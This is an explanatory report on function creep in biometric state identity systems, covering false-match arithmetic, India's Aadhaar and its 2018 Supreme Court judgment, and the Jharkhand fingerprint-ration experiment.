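# Function creep in biometric state identity systems and its lessons for AI in government

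## Biometric identity systems and the meaning of function creep

A biometric identity system links an official record to a person's body. A government office captures a person's face, fingerprints or irises, stores measurements of them with a name or number, and later compares a person with the stored measurements. States use such systems to issue passports, pay welfare, register voters, process asylum claims and check travellers at borders. India's Aadhaar, the largest, covers more than a billion people.

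Richer countries mostly built official identity on birth registration, with the birth certificate leading to a driving licence and then a passport. *Biometric Identity*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reports that as many as 70% of births go unregistered in some poorer countries, where a fingerprint can replace the missing birth certificate. Pakistan used fingerprint cards to get reconstruction grants to families after severe floods, with little of the money going astray. Biometrics reportedly helped Nigeria find more than 60,000 "ghost workers" on the government payroll. The article also describes darker American precedents. Before the Civil War some free black people had to carry certificates listing their complexion, build and scars, and anyone without adequate papers risked arrest or enslavement. After 1892 Chinese residents had to carry certificates or face deportation.

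Identity records tend to gain new users. The United States created the Social Security number for a limited purpose, but it quickly became the common key to various federal and private databases. In several countries, cards issued only for voter registration have become de facto national identity cards. Critics call this function creep, a gradual change in how a data system is used that alters its character without open debate. Others see the reuse as a benefit.

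The history matters beyond biometrics because governments are now building machine-learning systems into core state functions such as deciding benefit claims, policing and border control. These AI systems include general-purpose models, which can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each one. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) covers one example, welfare administration in US states and counties.

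### From a face to a decision

Suppose a woman applies for an identity card. A clerk photographs her and attaches the picture to a new record with her name and number. This first capture of her biometrics and their link to a record is called enrolment. Software finds the face in the picture, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers, called the biometric template. Although the template is only a list of numbers, an attacker can with some difficulty turn it back into something resembling the face, according to the US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A template can also reveal traits such as sex.

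A year later she comes to collect a payment, and a camera takes a second picture. Software makes a second template, treats both templates as points in a space of many dimensions, and measures the distance between them. It converts this distance into a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. Two pictures of the same person never match exactly because light, expression, head angle and camera noise vary. The score is not a probability, and its scale depends on the vendor. One vendor's scores run from 0 to 1, another's from 2 to 3, and another's from 0 to 19,000, and no standard defines a strong score. The system's owner therefore has to choose a threshold, often on the vendor's advice, at which the system treats two templates as the same person's. Whether the woman gets her payment depends partly on that choice.

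The comparison can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the templates of two different people score above the threshold, and an impostor collects a claimant's money. In a false non-match, two templates of the same person score below it, and a genuine claimant goes home without the money. (The camera may also fail to get a usable picture.) Because one threshold governs both errors, raising it to keep impostors out also turns away more genuine claimants whose faces have aged or whose photographs are poor. Under the error definitions of the US standards institute, NIST (2019), a high enough threshold brings the false match rate to zero and the false non-match rate to one, so the system rejects everybody. A better algorithm can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one while increasing the other.

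NIST's one-to-one face tests use a default false match rate of one in a million, which means an algorithm accepts about one impostor in a million. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs, or roughly one in 93, in a test on border photographs, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026. It ranked 112th in that test, in a field of more than 350.

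### Checking one record and searching a million

The woman at the payment counter went through verification, or one-to-one comparison. She claimed a record, and the software compared her with that record alone. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, an official has a face or a fingerprint but no claimed record, and searches the whole database to find out whose it is. In most systems, a search repeats the one-to-one comparison for every record, which raises the chance of a false match.

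Take the false match rate of one in a million. In verification, an impostor succeeds once in a million attempts. Now search a database of a million records with a photograph of somebody who is not in it. Each comparison has a chance of 1 − 10⁻⁶ of correctly producing no match, and for the search to come back empty all million comparisons must do so. The chance of that is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one false match is the remainder:

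1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, derives the general form, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the false match rate for one comparison and N the number of records. Daugman's own example is a verifier that wrongly accepts one impostor in a thousand. That may be good enough for a door. In a search of 2,000 records it produces at least one false match 86% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a system that searches N records has to be about N times better per comparison than a verifier to offer the same protection. At one in a million per comparison, the formula gives these results:

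| Records searched | Chance of at least one false match | Average false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The formula is a simplification because it assumes a separate comparison for every record, and NIST points out that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently. It also assumes that any two people are equally unlike each other, although relatives can look much more alike than strangers. In a test described by the National Academies, examiners hid a woman's photograph among 12 million unrelated ones and searched with her sister's. Every algorithm returned the hidden photograph as the closest match. "One in a million" is also an average, and false match rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand, depending on the algorithm.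 Rates are higher for women and the very old and, in many algorithms, for African and Asian faces.

The formula also assumes a fixed threshold, but a competent operator would make it stricter before searching. How many true matches this misses depends on the body part. Iris systems measure the share of bits that differ between two iris codes. According to *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, accepting a match with 33% differing bits gives one false match in 4 million comparisons, while lowering the limit to 30% gives one in 1.5 billion. The false non-match rate barely rises. Face systems have less room to tighten the threshold without missing true matches. The National Academies still consider face search workable with several hundred million records, because the highest score among strangers rises only slowly as a database grows, much as the tallest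 person in a crowd of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in 1,000. Identical twins are an exception because no usable threshold separates their faces.

This is consistent with the high accuracy figures that vendors and agencies often quote. The leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million police photographs, but that figure covers only searches for people who were in the database and had good photographs. False matches come mainly from searches for people who are not in the database.

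Even a system meant purely for verification may need to search its whole database when someone enrolls, to check that they aren't already in it. Once N people have enrolled, the system has compared every possible pair, or N(N − 1)/2 pairs. *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, by Daugman, calls this the biometric birthday problem, after the puzzle in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, at least one false match becomes more likely than not with only 1,177 people. Daugman concludes that checking India's population by face alone would have produced an overwhelming number of false matches. Daugman developed the iris method that performs best in this comparison, but that does not affect the number of pairs.

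So a database that works well for verification can perform poorly when officials start to search it, even though its records are unchanged. The errors also affect different people. At the payment counter, a false match involves an impostor and the person whose record the impostor claimed. In a police search, every enrolled person is a candidate, so a false match can implicate someone who claimed nothing and was nowhere near the scene. Criminal investigators also commonly use no match threshold. The software returns the closest faces, perhaps fifty, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human reviewer picks from them. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research finding that larger databases are more likely to contain a strong lookalike. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces, a list of fifty gives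 about a 40% chance of a mistake. The National Academies trace recent false arrests involving face recognition to errors of this type.

Switching a biometric system from checking identities to searching for them requires only central storage and different software, not new enrolment. Better algorithms can also find matching pairs in an old database that earlier ones missed. A proposed US worker identity card, which never became law, would have kept biometrics only on each worker's card, so that officials physically could not search them all together. Aadhaar lacks that obstacle because it stores biometrics centrally.

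### What Koops means by function creep

Writers on technology and surveillance used the phrase "function creep" for years without analysing it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined it as a change to the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, when that change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

In that definition, "proper activity" refers to what a system is supposed to do, so the definition rests on a norm as well as a technical description. "Transformative" means that the system changes in kind, as when the police start searching welfare photographs, and not just in size, as when ten more welfare offices adopt the same one-to-one check. "Imperceptibly" means that the change comes gradually, in steps that each look too small to argue about. Together, these two features make the change contestable, because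 people end up with a different system from the one they accepted, and nobody has asked them. Innovation may also transform a system, but Koops calls a transformation creep when its promoters have not sufficiently acknowledged it as one.

"Creep" suggests slowness, stealth and uncanniness, as Koops observes, and nobody uses it as praise. People who call a new use of data "function creep" are claiming that seemingly steady growth includes a break from earlier uses, and they are demanding a debate about it. The label therefore cannot settle whether the new use is wrong, because an official can reply that the change really is slight, or can hold the debate and win it.

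Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that definitions like this one treat creep as an exception, when developers build algorithmic systems to be open to new uses from the start. Kornweitz's main case comes from Syria. The World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers there then feared retribution from the Assad government on suspicion of supplying data to American agencies. The partnership put people in danger without changing the system's function. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to personal data.

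The objection is largely right about biometric databases, because a central store of templates is searchable from the day it opens. It is weaker against Koops's definition, which depends on whether reuse is acknowledged, since even routine reuse can go unacknowledged. The Syrian case does expose a gap in the definition, which covers only actual change, because the danger there came from the mere possibility of reuse.

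*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* interprets function creep as expansion "without an explicit decision", which is narrower than Koops's wording. Under Koops's, a ministry can explicitly decide, in a memo or a contract, to open a database to a new agency, and the change is still creep if nobody presents it to the public as a change in kind.

An extension that a legislature openly debates and enacts is not function creep, even if the law is bad. EU lawmakers widened Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum claims, through published regulations, so opponents have to argue about the substance of those regulations. The boundary is not always clear, because a parliament can pass a clause that looks technical without anyone mentioning its effect, or pass a series of laws that each take the last one as the starting point. Koops describes such ratchet effects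 as related to function creep.

Biometric systems can also cause serious harm without function creep. The National Academies give the example of a workplace clock that fails to match an employee's face and offers no other way to sign in, so her employer may conclude that she never came to work. A family can likewise lose its food ration because of a false non-match. This is an exclusion error, the denial of a benefit to someone entitled to it, and a rule against new uses would not prevent it because the system is being used for its announced purpose.

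### Purpose limitation and impact assessment

Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation which collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bans further processing incompatible with them. Kornweitz notes that it is often unclear which uses are incompatible, and that broad police and intelligence mandates allow agencies to override the principle in the name of national security. The rule can therefore be weakest in the cases where people most want it. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou have proposed building it into police software, so that if a compatibility problem arises, the analysis pauses until a human clears it. Kornweitz replies that pausing also harms people, for instance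 someone who needs the processing to finish before an office will issue a document.

An impact assessment is a written study of a system's risks to people's rights, which the responsible body makes before using the system. For the identity card in the example above, it would record the threshold, both error rates, what happens to a cardholder whom the machine rejects, and who may query the database. Because the assessment is made before the system is used, it can miss the risks of later uses. People assessing one-to-one checks at a payment counter have no reason to estimate how often a police search would pick out the wrong cardholder. In Kornweitz's account, Koops proposes repeating the assessment. The people in charge would regularly examine what the system now does and, where its function has shifted, either justify the change or take measures to make it more acceptable. The arithmetic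 in the one-in-a-million example shows why a move from checking to searching would call for a new study even if the software, the threshold and every record stayed the same.

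## India: how Aadhaar spread beyond welfare

The Indian government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) by notification on 28 January 2009 to give every resident a 12-digit number tied to biometrics, called Aadhaar. The authority issued the first number in 2010, but Parliament passed no law on Aadhaar until 2016, as the lawyer Vrinda Bhandari recounts in *Governing ID*. Officials presented enrolment as voluntary.

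When India introduced Aadhaar, it had no central identity document, and a third of the country had no birth certificate, according to *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025). Aadhaar was meant to fill this gap and to reduce leakage, which is public money paid out as benefits that never reaches the people entitled to it. The campaign group Access Now doubts that Aadhaar did much for people without papers. Its paper *Busting the Dangerous Myths of Big ID Programs* (Sawhney, Chima and Aggarwal, 2021) cites enrolment figures in which only 0.03% of people joined through an "introducer", the route for those with no other document. Most of the rest already had some form of ID.

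Aadhaar's planners had commercial uses in mind from the start, though the public argument was about welfare. In December 2009 a UIDAI committee described a platform for "government and commercial service providers", as Ranganathan (2023) notes in *The Economy (and Regulatory Practice) That Biometrics Inspires*. The case can still count as function creep under Koops's definition, which depends on whether the promoters of a change openly acknowledge it as one.

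### How the system answers a query

Aadhaar keeps everyone's records in one central database. UIDAI says each record contains a name, address, gender, date of birth, photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans, plus a mobile number and email address if the person offers them. *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks* (2023) reports that when someone enrols, systems from three vendors run a one-to-many search for the same biometrics under another number.

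In everyday use, a ration shop or a bank sends UIDAI a person's number with, say, a fingerprint, and UIDAI compares it with that person's record and answers yes or no. A second service, e-KYC (from the banking phrase "know your customer"), returns the person's name, address and other demographic details, which saves companies the cost of checking them door to door. Aadhaar does not support biometric identification, as *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out, so a bank cannot submit a fingerprint alone and ask whose it is. This limits reuse, but only because UIDAI chooses not to offer such a service, since its check for duplicates already requires the ability to search by biometrics.

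Each check also creates a record. UIDAI learns which organisation sent the request and from which registered device, but the law bars it from collecting the purpose of the check. UIDAI's regulations originally required it to keep these authentication logs for six months and then archive them for five years, as the Supreme Court of India set out in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). The requesting organisation, which knows the purpose, keeps its own log.

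In January 2018 UIDAI introduced the virtual ID, a temporary 16-digit number that a person can give out in place of the permanent one and later revoke. A company that receives only virtual IDs cannot use the Aadhaar number to match its customer list with another company's. The protection works only if people use it, and about two years later, when Bhandari wrote, the government had still issued no regulations on how to generate one. (UIDAI also gives each organisation a different token for the same person.)

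UIDAI began moving to face authentication in 2021, and the method had supported more than a billion transactions by early 2025, Larkin and DiResta report. UIDAI had photographed everyone at enrolment, so it could use these ordinary identity photographs for biometric authentication without enrolling anyone again.

### How a voluntary number became a requirement

By 2015 more than 800 million people had enrolled in Aadhaar, and the government had largely limited use of the ID number to welfare. The economist Reetika Khera (2019) dates its spread beyond welfare to 2016, when Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act.

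The Supreme Court had tried to keep Aadhaar voluntary while it considered challenges to it. According to an article in The Wire, the court issued six orders, first telling the government not to make Aadhaar mandatory and later restricting it to voluntary use in six schemes. Central and state governments kept adding requirements. The Caravan's *Ten Things For Which Aadhaar Was Made Mandatory* (2017) lists examples from after an October 2015 order.

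Section 7 of the 2016 Act gave the government a statutory power to demand Aadhaar from anyone who wants a subsidy, benefit or service paid for out of the Consolidated Fund of India, the state's main account. According to The Quint, the government sent ministries a circular in November 2016 telling them to prescribe Aadhaar by amending their rules or issuing circulars of their own. Ministers told the Parliament of India that each department decided which of its schemes to link to Aadhaar, and that only that department kept records of the linking. No one therefore had to decide or justify how many schemes were linked overall.

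The number of schemes linked to Aadhaar grew quickly. As of September 2016, departments had partly seeded 78 schemes, attaching people's Aadhaar numbers to some of their records. By late 2017 the government had formally notified more than 250 schemes under section 7, according to Bhandari, who cites *Mandatory Aadhaar Linkage* (2017), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to a parliamentary question. By June 2021 the figure was 312, according to information given to the Rajya Sabha (2021), India's upper house. Seeding and notification are different measures, so the first figure is only roughly comparable with the other two. A count of at least 558 uses in 2017 also circulates, but its original source is unclear. The nearest documented figure is the 530 programmes that IndiaSpend described in March 2017 as ready to be linked.

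Many of the added uses affected people with little power to refuse. Down To Earth reported that rural children needed an Aadhaar number to get a midday meal, and tuberculosis patients needed one to get treatment under a government scheme. The US digital rights group EFF (2017) found the same requirement for HIV medication. It also described police in the Alwar district of Rajasthan preparing an app that would link biometric information to the national crime-tracking network.

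The largest extensions before the 2018 judgment used different kinds of legal instrument. The dates and reasons below come mainly from the Supreme Court, but the date of the banking rule comes from The Hindu.

| Date | Use | Instrument | Government's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Subsidies, benefits and services | Aadhaar Act, section 7, followed by notifications for particular schemes | Benefits should reach the people they are meant for |
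| 2017 | Tax returns and tax numbers (PAN) | Statute: section 139AA of the Income Tax Act | Removes duplicate tax numbers that people use for evasion |
| March 2017 | Existing mobile phone subscriptions | Circular from the telecommunications department | Re-verifies who holds each number |
| June 2017 | New and existing bank accounts | Amended money-laundering rules | Exposes accounts in false names, money laundering and terrorist financing |

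A requirement can also arise without any such instrument. UIDAI (2018) reported that more than 99% of adults had enrolled by February 2018. With coverage that high, an office that insists on Aadhaar turns away very few people and has little reason to keep accepting other documents. UIDAI encouraged this practice in its *Annual Report 2017-18* (2019), which advertised a "Universal ID" for driving licences, tax numbers, bank accounts and passports. By then UIDAI had authorised 304 organisations to run checks, only 49 of which it counted as government bodies.

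### The 2018 judgment

Five judges ruled on the challenges on 26 September 2018. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote the majority opinion for himself and two others. Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote separately and agreed on most points, and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented.

The judges applied a test from an earlier nine-judge decision in the same litigation, which had recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that test, the state may restrict privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim, and by proportionate means. The majority divided proportionality into four stages: the measure must have a legitimate goal, it must be a suitable way of reaching that goal, there must be no less restrictive alternative that works equally well, and the burden on the person must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

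The Supreme Court majority upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare. The 2016 Act gave this use a legal basis, and the aim was to deliver schemes involving 3% of GDP to people who needed them. The majority thought the data collected was minimal, and weighed a claimant's privacy against the same claimant's right to food, shelter and employment. It conceded that enrolment "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who wants a benefit. It treated the claim that failed fingerprint checks excluded some claimants as unproven.

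All five judges rejected the telephone circular, which failed at the first step because a circular is not a law. The banking requirement had legal rules behind it, but the majority found it disproportionate. Customers who failed to link an existing account would lose the use of it, which they regarded as depriving people of their property. Only Bhushan would have upheld the requirement.

The court upheld the tax requirement although its purpose, catching false identities, was much the same. The majority reasoned that people who had already given the state information to get a tax number could not reasonably expect to withhold what Aadhaar required. This reasoning is not very convincing, because taxpayers had not necessarily given anyone their fingerprints, and bank customers had also handed over identity documents. The firmer distinction is that Parliament itself had enacted the tax requirement.

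The court ended most private use of Aadhaar by striking down the part of section 57 that let companies and individuals check people's identities against it on the basis of a contract. The majority and Bhushan held that a contract could not substitute for a law. The majority also read the section's phrase "for any purpose" to mean a purpose backed by law and open to review in court. Chandrachud rejected private use on other grounds, including the risk that companies would profile people and exploit their data without consent.

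The majority also set several limits on the state. Section 7 could cover only welfare benefits, not a pension that a government employee had earned. Schools could not require Aadhaar for admission, and no child could lose a benefit for lack of the number. UIDAI could keep authentication logs for no more than six months. A court had to hear a person before disclosing their information. The majority wanted a more senior official to decide on disclosures for national security, preferably together with a judicial officer.

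The Supreme Court also upheld section 59 of the Aadhaar Act, which validated everything the government had done on the project between 2009 and 2016. People who had enrolled in those years could leave if they refused consent, but those who needed benefits would have to stay. The project therefore faced few legal consequences for collecting biometrics for seven years without a statute.

Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the entire programme, partly on procedural grounds. The government had passed the Act as a Money Bill, a category for taxing and spending that limits the role of the upper house. Chandrachud held that a law allowing the Aadhaar number to be used for any purpose did not belong in that category, and that the whole Act was therefore invalid. The majority disagreed because it saw the delivery of publicly funded benefits as the Act's main purpose.

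The judges disagreed more deeply about surveillance. The majority reasoned that UIDAI doesn't learn the purpose or location of a check, that other agencies' data stays in separate silos, and that the law forbids merging them. Chandrachud argued in dissent that once departments and companies add the same number to every database, anybody with access can link the records and reconstruct a person's life. He also thought the logs could reveal where a person's transactions had taken place over five years. Both accounts can be true, but the majority's depends on everyone obeying the prohibitions, and Chandrachud found no independent regulator to enforce them.

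In his dissent, Chandrachud held that Aadhaar failed the test of necessity because the state had not shown why a less intrusive form of identification would fail. He called section 7's broad wording on benefits and services a precursor to function creep. He would have ordered the data frozen for a year and then destroyed unless Parliament passed a law that met the judgment's standards.

### The return of private use

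Private companies regained access to Aadhaar in 2019, when the government issued an ordinance and Parliament followed it with an amending act. Parliament passed the act without public consultation, according to Bhandari. The amendment deleted section 57 but put new permissions elsewhere. Banks and telephone companies could again check customers against Aadhaar if the customer agreed, and customers could use an alternative such as a passport. People could also prove their identity "offline" with a digitally signed file or QR code, which didn't require querying the central database.

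Other parts of the amendment followed the judgment more closely. Except in national security cases, only a High Court judge could now order disclosure, after hearing the person concerned, and the order could not cover fingerprints or irises. In national security cases, the amendment required a higher-ranking official to authorize disclosure but did not require a judge. Children gained a right to leave Aadhaar at 18, but Bhandari points out that leaving is not a real option for an adult who pays tax or receives benefits.

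Supporters of restoring private access mostly cited cost and financial inclusion. Aadhaar checks had made it much cheaper to sign up customers, and supporters said this brought poorer people into the banking system. Ranganathan replies that a lack of identity documents was not the main barrier to banking, and thinks the government treated the judgment as "a procedural complication". UIDAI interpreted the remaining permissions broadly. It reopened e-KYC to private firms using an Aadhaar payment system on the ground that welfare money might pass through it.

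The amendment also let the central government prescribe further purposes "in the interest of State", in consultation with UIDAI. The government used that power in August 2020 to make rules on authentication for good governance, according to the Rajya Sabha answer. This met the court's demand for a law only in a limited sense, because Parliament had authorised new uses but left ministers to decide what they were.

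In January 2025 the government amended the rules to let approved private companies apply for access to Aadhaar, and presented this as a way to make services easier to use. *Public Infrastructure and Private Surveillance in India's Aadhaar System* (Huynh, 2025) examines HyperVerge, a company whose face-recognition software matches customers to Aadhaar entries. Under its privacy policy, HyperVerge may use personal information to train its models. A student who opens a bank account might agree to this without knowing that the company exists. However, the paper also reports that the ministry and UIDAI vet applicants, and that government bodies still account for more than half of all authentications.

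The judgment only partly narrowed the use of Aadhaar. It ended the legal duty to link a phone or bank account, which mattered to anyone threatened with losing one. It also shortened how long logs could be kept and, at least on paper, kept the number out of school admissions. But the tax and welfare requirements stayed, the list of notified schemes kept growing, and private companies regained much of the access they had lost. UIDAI says that India's digital journey "truly picked up pace" with Aadhaar after the ruling. For private use, the judgment mainly changed the legal basis from contracts and circulars to consent under a statute and permission under rules.

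How well consent protects people depends on whether they can refuse without penalty. Larkin and DiResta find that banking and healthcare require Aadhaar in most cases, and some public offices and companies have kept demanding it in defiance of the judgment. Biometric Update reported that when India's digital health records reached 140 million registrations, 96% were linked to Aadhaar, although people could register with a mobile number instead. Many people may have used Aadhaar because it was convenient, and the figure doesn't separate them from those who felt pressured. But it shows how little people may use an alternative once almost everybody has an Aadhaar number.

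India has been slow to introduce the independent protection that Chandrachud found missing. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, but it was only partly in force in early 2026, and full compliance was not due until May 2027, according to the website ComplianceHub.Wiki. The site also describes a new Aadhaar app and a planned link to Google Wallet.

### Aadhaar and the electoral roll

Aadhaar has also become part of the dispute over who may vote. Residents, including foreigners, can get an Aadhaar number, and under the Act it is not proof of citizenship. UIDAI has admitted in court that none of its officials checks whether the documents people show at enrolment are genuine. An Aadhaar record is therefore good evidence that a person's fingerprints match a number, but much weaker evidence of their age, address or right to vote.

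In 2025 the Election Commission began an intensive revision of the electoral roll in Bihar. That September the Supreme Court told it to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. This helped voters with few other documents, so in this case wider use of Aadhaar could protect the right to vote. Anand's *Yes SIR, no voters* reports that the revision removed 4.7 million names between June and September 2025, but that total includes removals on every ground and does not measure Aadhaar's effect.

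In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the central government, the states and the Election Commission to respond to a petition that would confine Aadhaar to proof of identity, as Roy reports in *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea*. The petitioner, Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay, alleges that illegal immigrants obtain the number through weak checks and then use it to register as voters and claim welfare, according to *SC Notice on Plea to Curb Aadhaar Use for Voter Registration* (2026). Earlier challengers mostly feared that Aadhaar would reveal too much about its holders, whereas Upadhyay objects that officials rely on it for facts it was never designed to establish.

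The court was still hearing disputes over the wider roll revision in late October 2026. It questioned the commission's practice of flagging voters for a "logical discrepancy" in their records and urged the commission to contact people missing from the draft roll, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026).

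## India: who lost food rations when fingerprints were required

When the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, the majority treated the claim that fingerprint checks excluded people as unproven. The strongest evidence since then comes from Jharkhand, a poor state where economists tracked people's food rations as shops began requiring fingerprints.

The shops belong to the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme, which costs about 1% of GDP. A household with a ration card can buy 5 kg of grain a month for each member at 80–90% below the market price. The dealers who run the shops therefore have an incentive to sell the grain elsewhere, and by one estimate 42% of it was diverted nationwide in 2011–12. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) distinguishes identity fraud, in which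 a dealer claims grain for people who do not exist or do not turn up, from quantity fraud, in which a real customer gets less than she is entitled to. A fingerprint check can catch identity fraud but not quantity fraud, because a dealer can still give too little grain to a customer who has scanned her finger.

### The Jharkhand experiment

In August 2016 the Jharkhand government began putting fingerprint readers in ration shops. In 81% of shops the reader worked online. There, the dealer typed in the ration card number, and the screen listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The dealer selected the person at the counter, who then scanned a finger for the Aadhaar check. If the check failed three times, the customer could ask for a one-time code by text message. Most of the other shops had no reliable signal, so their machines stored the print without checking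 it on the spot.

Under the old system, anyone listed on a household's ration card could use it to collect the grain, and neighbours sometimes collected it for them. The fingerprint system had no working manual override, so a household with no Aadhaar number linked to its card could not collect its grain.

For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) worked with the state to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines. The state equipped 87 first and kept the other 45 as a control group until April and May 2017. The sub-districts were in ten districts drawn at random from 17, so the results represent 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households.

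The economists used government records to find the value of the food sent to each shop, and repeatedly surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiary households to find the value that people received. They counted the difference as leakage. Without the survey, they could not have told whether a cut in supplies had reduced theft or taken food from poor families.

In the control group, about 20% of the value of the rations sent out never reached beneficiaries, mainly because 15% of households got nothing in a given month. The survey team found and interviewed 97% of the sampled households, so at most 3% were "ghosts" that existed only on paper. Among real households that never collected rations, only 1% said they had not tried because they did not need the food. False identities therefore accounted for little of the loss when Jharkhand introduced its identity check.

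### What the fingerprint checks did

By early 2017, 91% of households in the first group of sub-districts reported that their shop was using the machine, compared with 6% in the control group. Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage. They could not have reduced it much, because the government still sent each shop enough grain for everyone on its list, whatever the machine recorded. The average value of the rations people received hardly changed.

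The time and travel needed to collect rations cost a household 7 rupees more a month, a 17% rise from a base of 41, and the number of wasted trips to the shop doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 a month.

Some of the worst-off households lost rations, though this did not show up in the averages. The share of people who received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which scales up to almost 300,000 people across the sub-districts and districts that got the machines early. This estimate is fairly weak on its own (p < 0.1), since a gap this large would arise by chance up to one time in ten if the checks had no effect. The evidence is firmer for the 23% of households whose cards were unseeded when the experiment began. They lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of food a month, and their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, a 50% increase. They were also poorer and less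 educated than the seeded households.

In this experiment, people lost food mainly because a link between two records was missing, and the quality of the fingerprint scan hardly mattered for them. Muralidharan and colleagues also measured signal strength at the shops and found no worse effects where it was weak, although many critics had expected poor mobile coverage to cause the harm.

### Cutting grain supplies to match the records

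In July 2017 the state began the second stage, which it called reconciliation. It used the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent only the additional grain the dealer would need for the next month.

For example, a dealer might receive 100 sacks a month and hand out 85. After eight months, the records show 120 sacks in stock. Under the new rule, the government sends nothing in the first month because the dealer has enough, then 65 sacks in the second month and 85 in each month after that. Customers lose nothing if the 120 sacks exist, but if the dealer has already sold them, there is no grain to hand out in the first month.

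The state counted stock from the day each shop first used its machine. Shops in the early group had about eleven months of records and those in the control group had about two, so the original randomisation also determined how severely the new rule affected them.

| | Machines for about 11 months | Machines for about 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsold grain on record per shop, end of June 2017 | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
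| Fall in value of rice and wheat supplied, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Share of that fall that beneficiaries bore, first month | 34% | 22% |
| Share that beneficiaries bore, four-month average | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of people receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

The rest of each fall in supply was a reduction in leakage. In the early group, reduced leakage made up about two-thirds of the first month's cut, and food lost to recipients made up the other third. Over four months, the split was roughly even.

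Households also signed by fingerprint for more grain than they received. They had a reason to go along with this, because the government would send more grain the next month if the records showed the dealer handing out more. The biometric records thus showed accurately who had come to the shop but overstated how much grain they had received.

The estimate that 1.5–2 million people lost rations at some point adds the losses from both stages. About 300,000 of them lost rations at the fingerprint stage. For the supply cuts, Muralidharan and colleagues multiplied the rises in the last row of the table by the number of beneficiaries in each group. They did not know when the state's other districts had received their machines. If those districts were like the early group, 13% of 12.32 million people and 4.3% of 2.77 million lost their rations, about 1.7 million in all. If they were like the control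 group, the total is about 1.2 million. The range reflects uncertainty about this timing but leaves out sampling error in the percentages. The journal version (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same range.

Dealers and customers hated the new rule. Officials granted so many exceptions that they were barely enforcing it by October, and the state suspended it in November. It brought the rule back in August 2018, after the surveys ended.

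### The dispute over leakage

The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi did not dispute the first half of these results. With a colleague, they had already surveyed 890 Jharkhand households and concluded that fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain". On the website Ideas for India, they objected to the study's public summaries, which stated that leakage "did go down" without mentioning that the policy behind the fall had collapsed within four months. Some also implied that the evidence for this fall came from the randomised experiment.

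In their interpretation, the state had briefly recovered some of the grain that dealers had stolen earlier. Leakage is the grain supplied to dealers minus the grain households receive, so if a dealer has to hand out grain kept from last winter in July, measured leakage falls that month, even though the dealer may steal just as much in future. They also described a widow whose worn fingerprints will not scan. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, since it cost the dealer nothing. Once the state deducts unrecorded grain from the next delivery, the dealer bears the cost of that rice.

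Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar conceded in reply that they should have told readers which results were experimental, but they stood by the substance of their findings. In July 2017, supplies and leakage fell abruptly for the goods the rule covered, rice and wheat, but not for sugar, salt and kerosene. The fall was larger in the sub-districts randomly assigned to get machines earlier. Even before July, dealers in those areas expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, presumably because they expected to steal less. They preferred the first-month split to the four-month one because the state was still applying its own rule in the first month.

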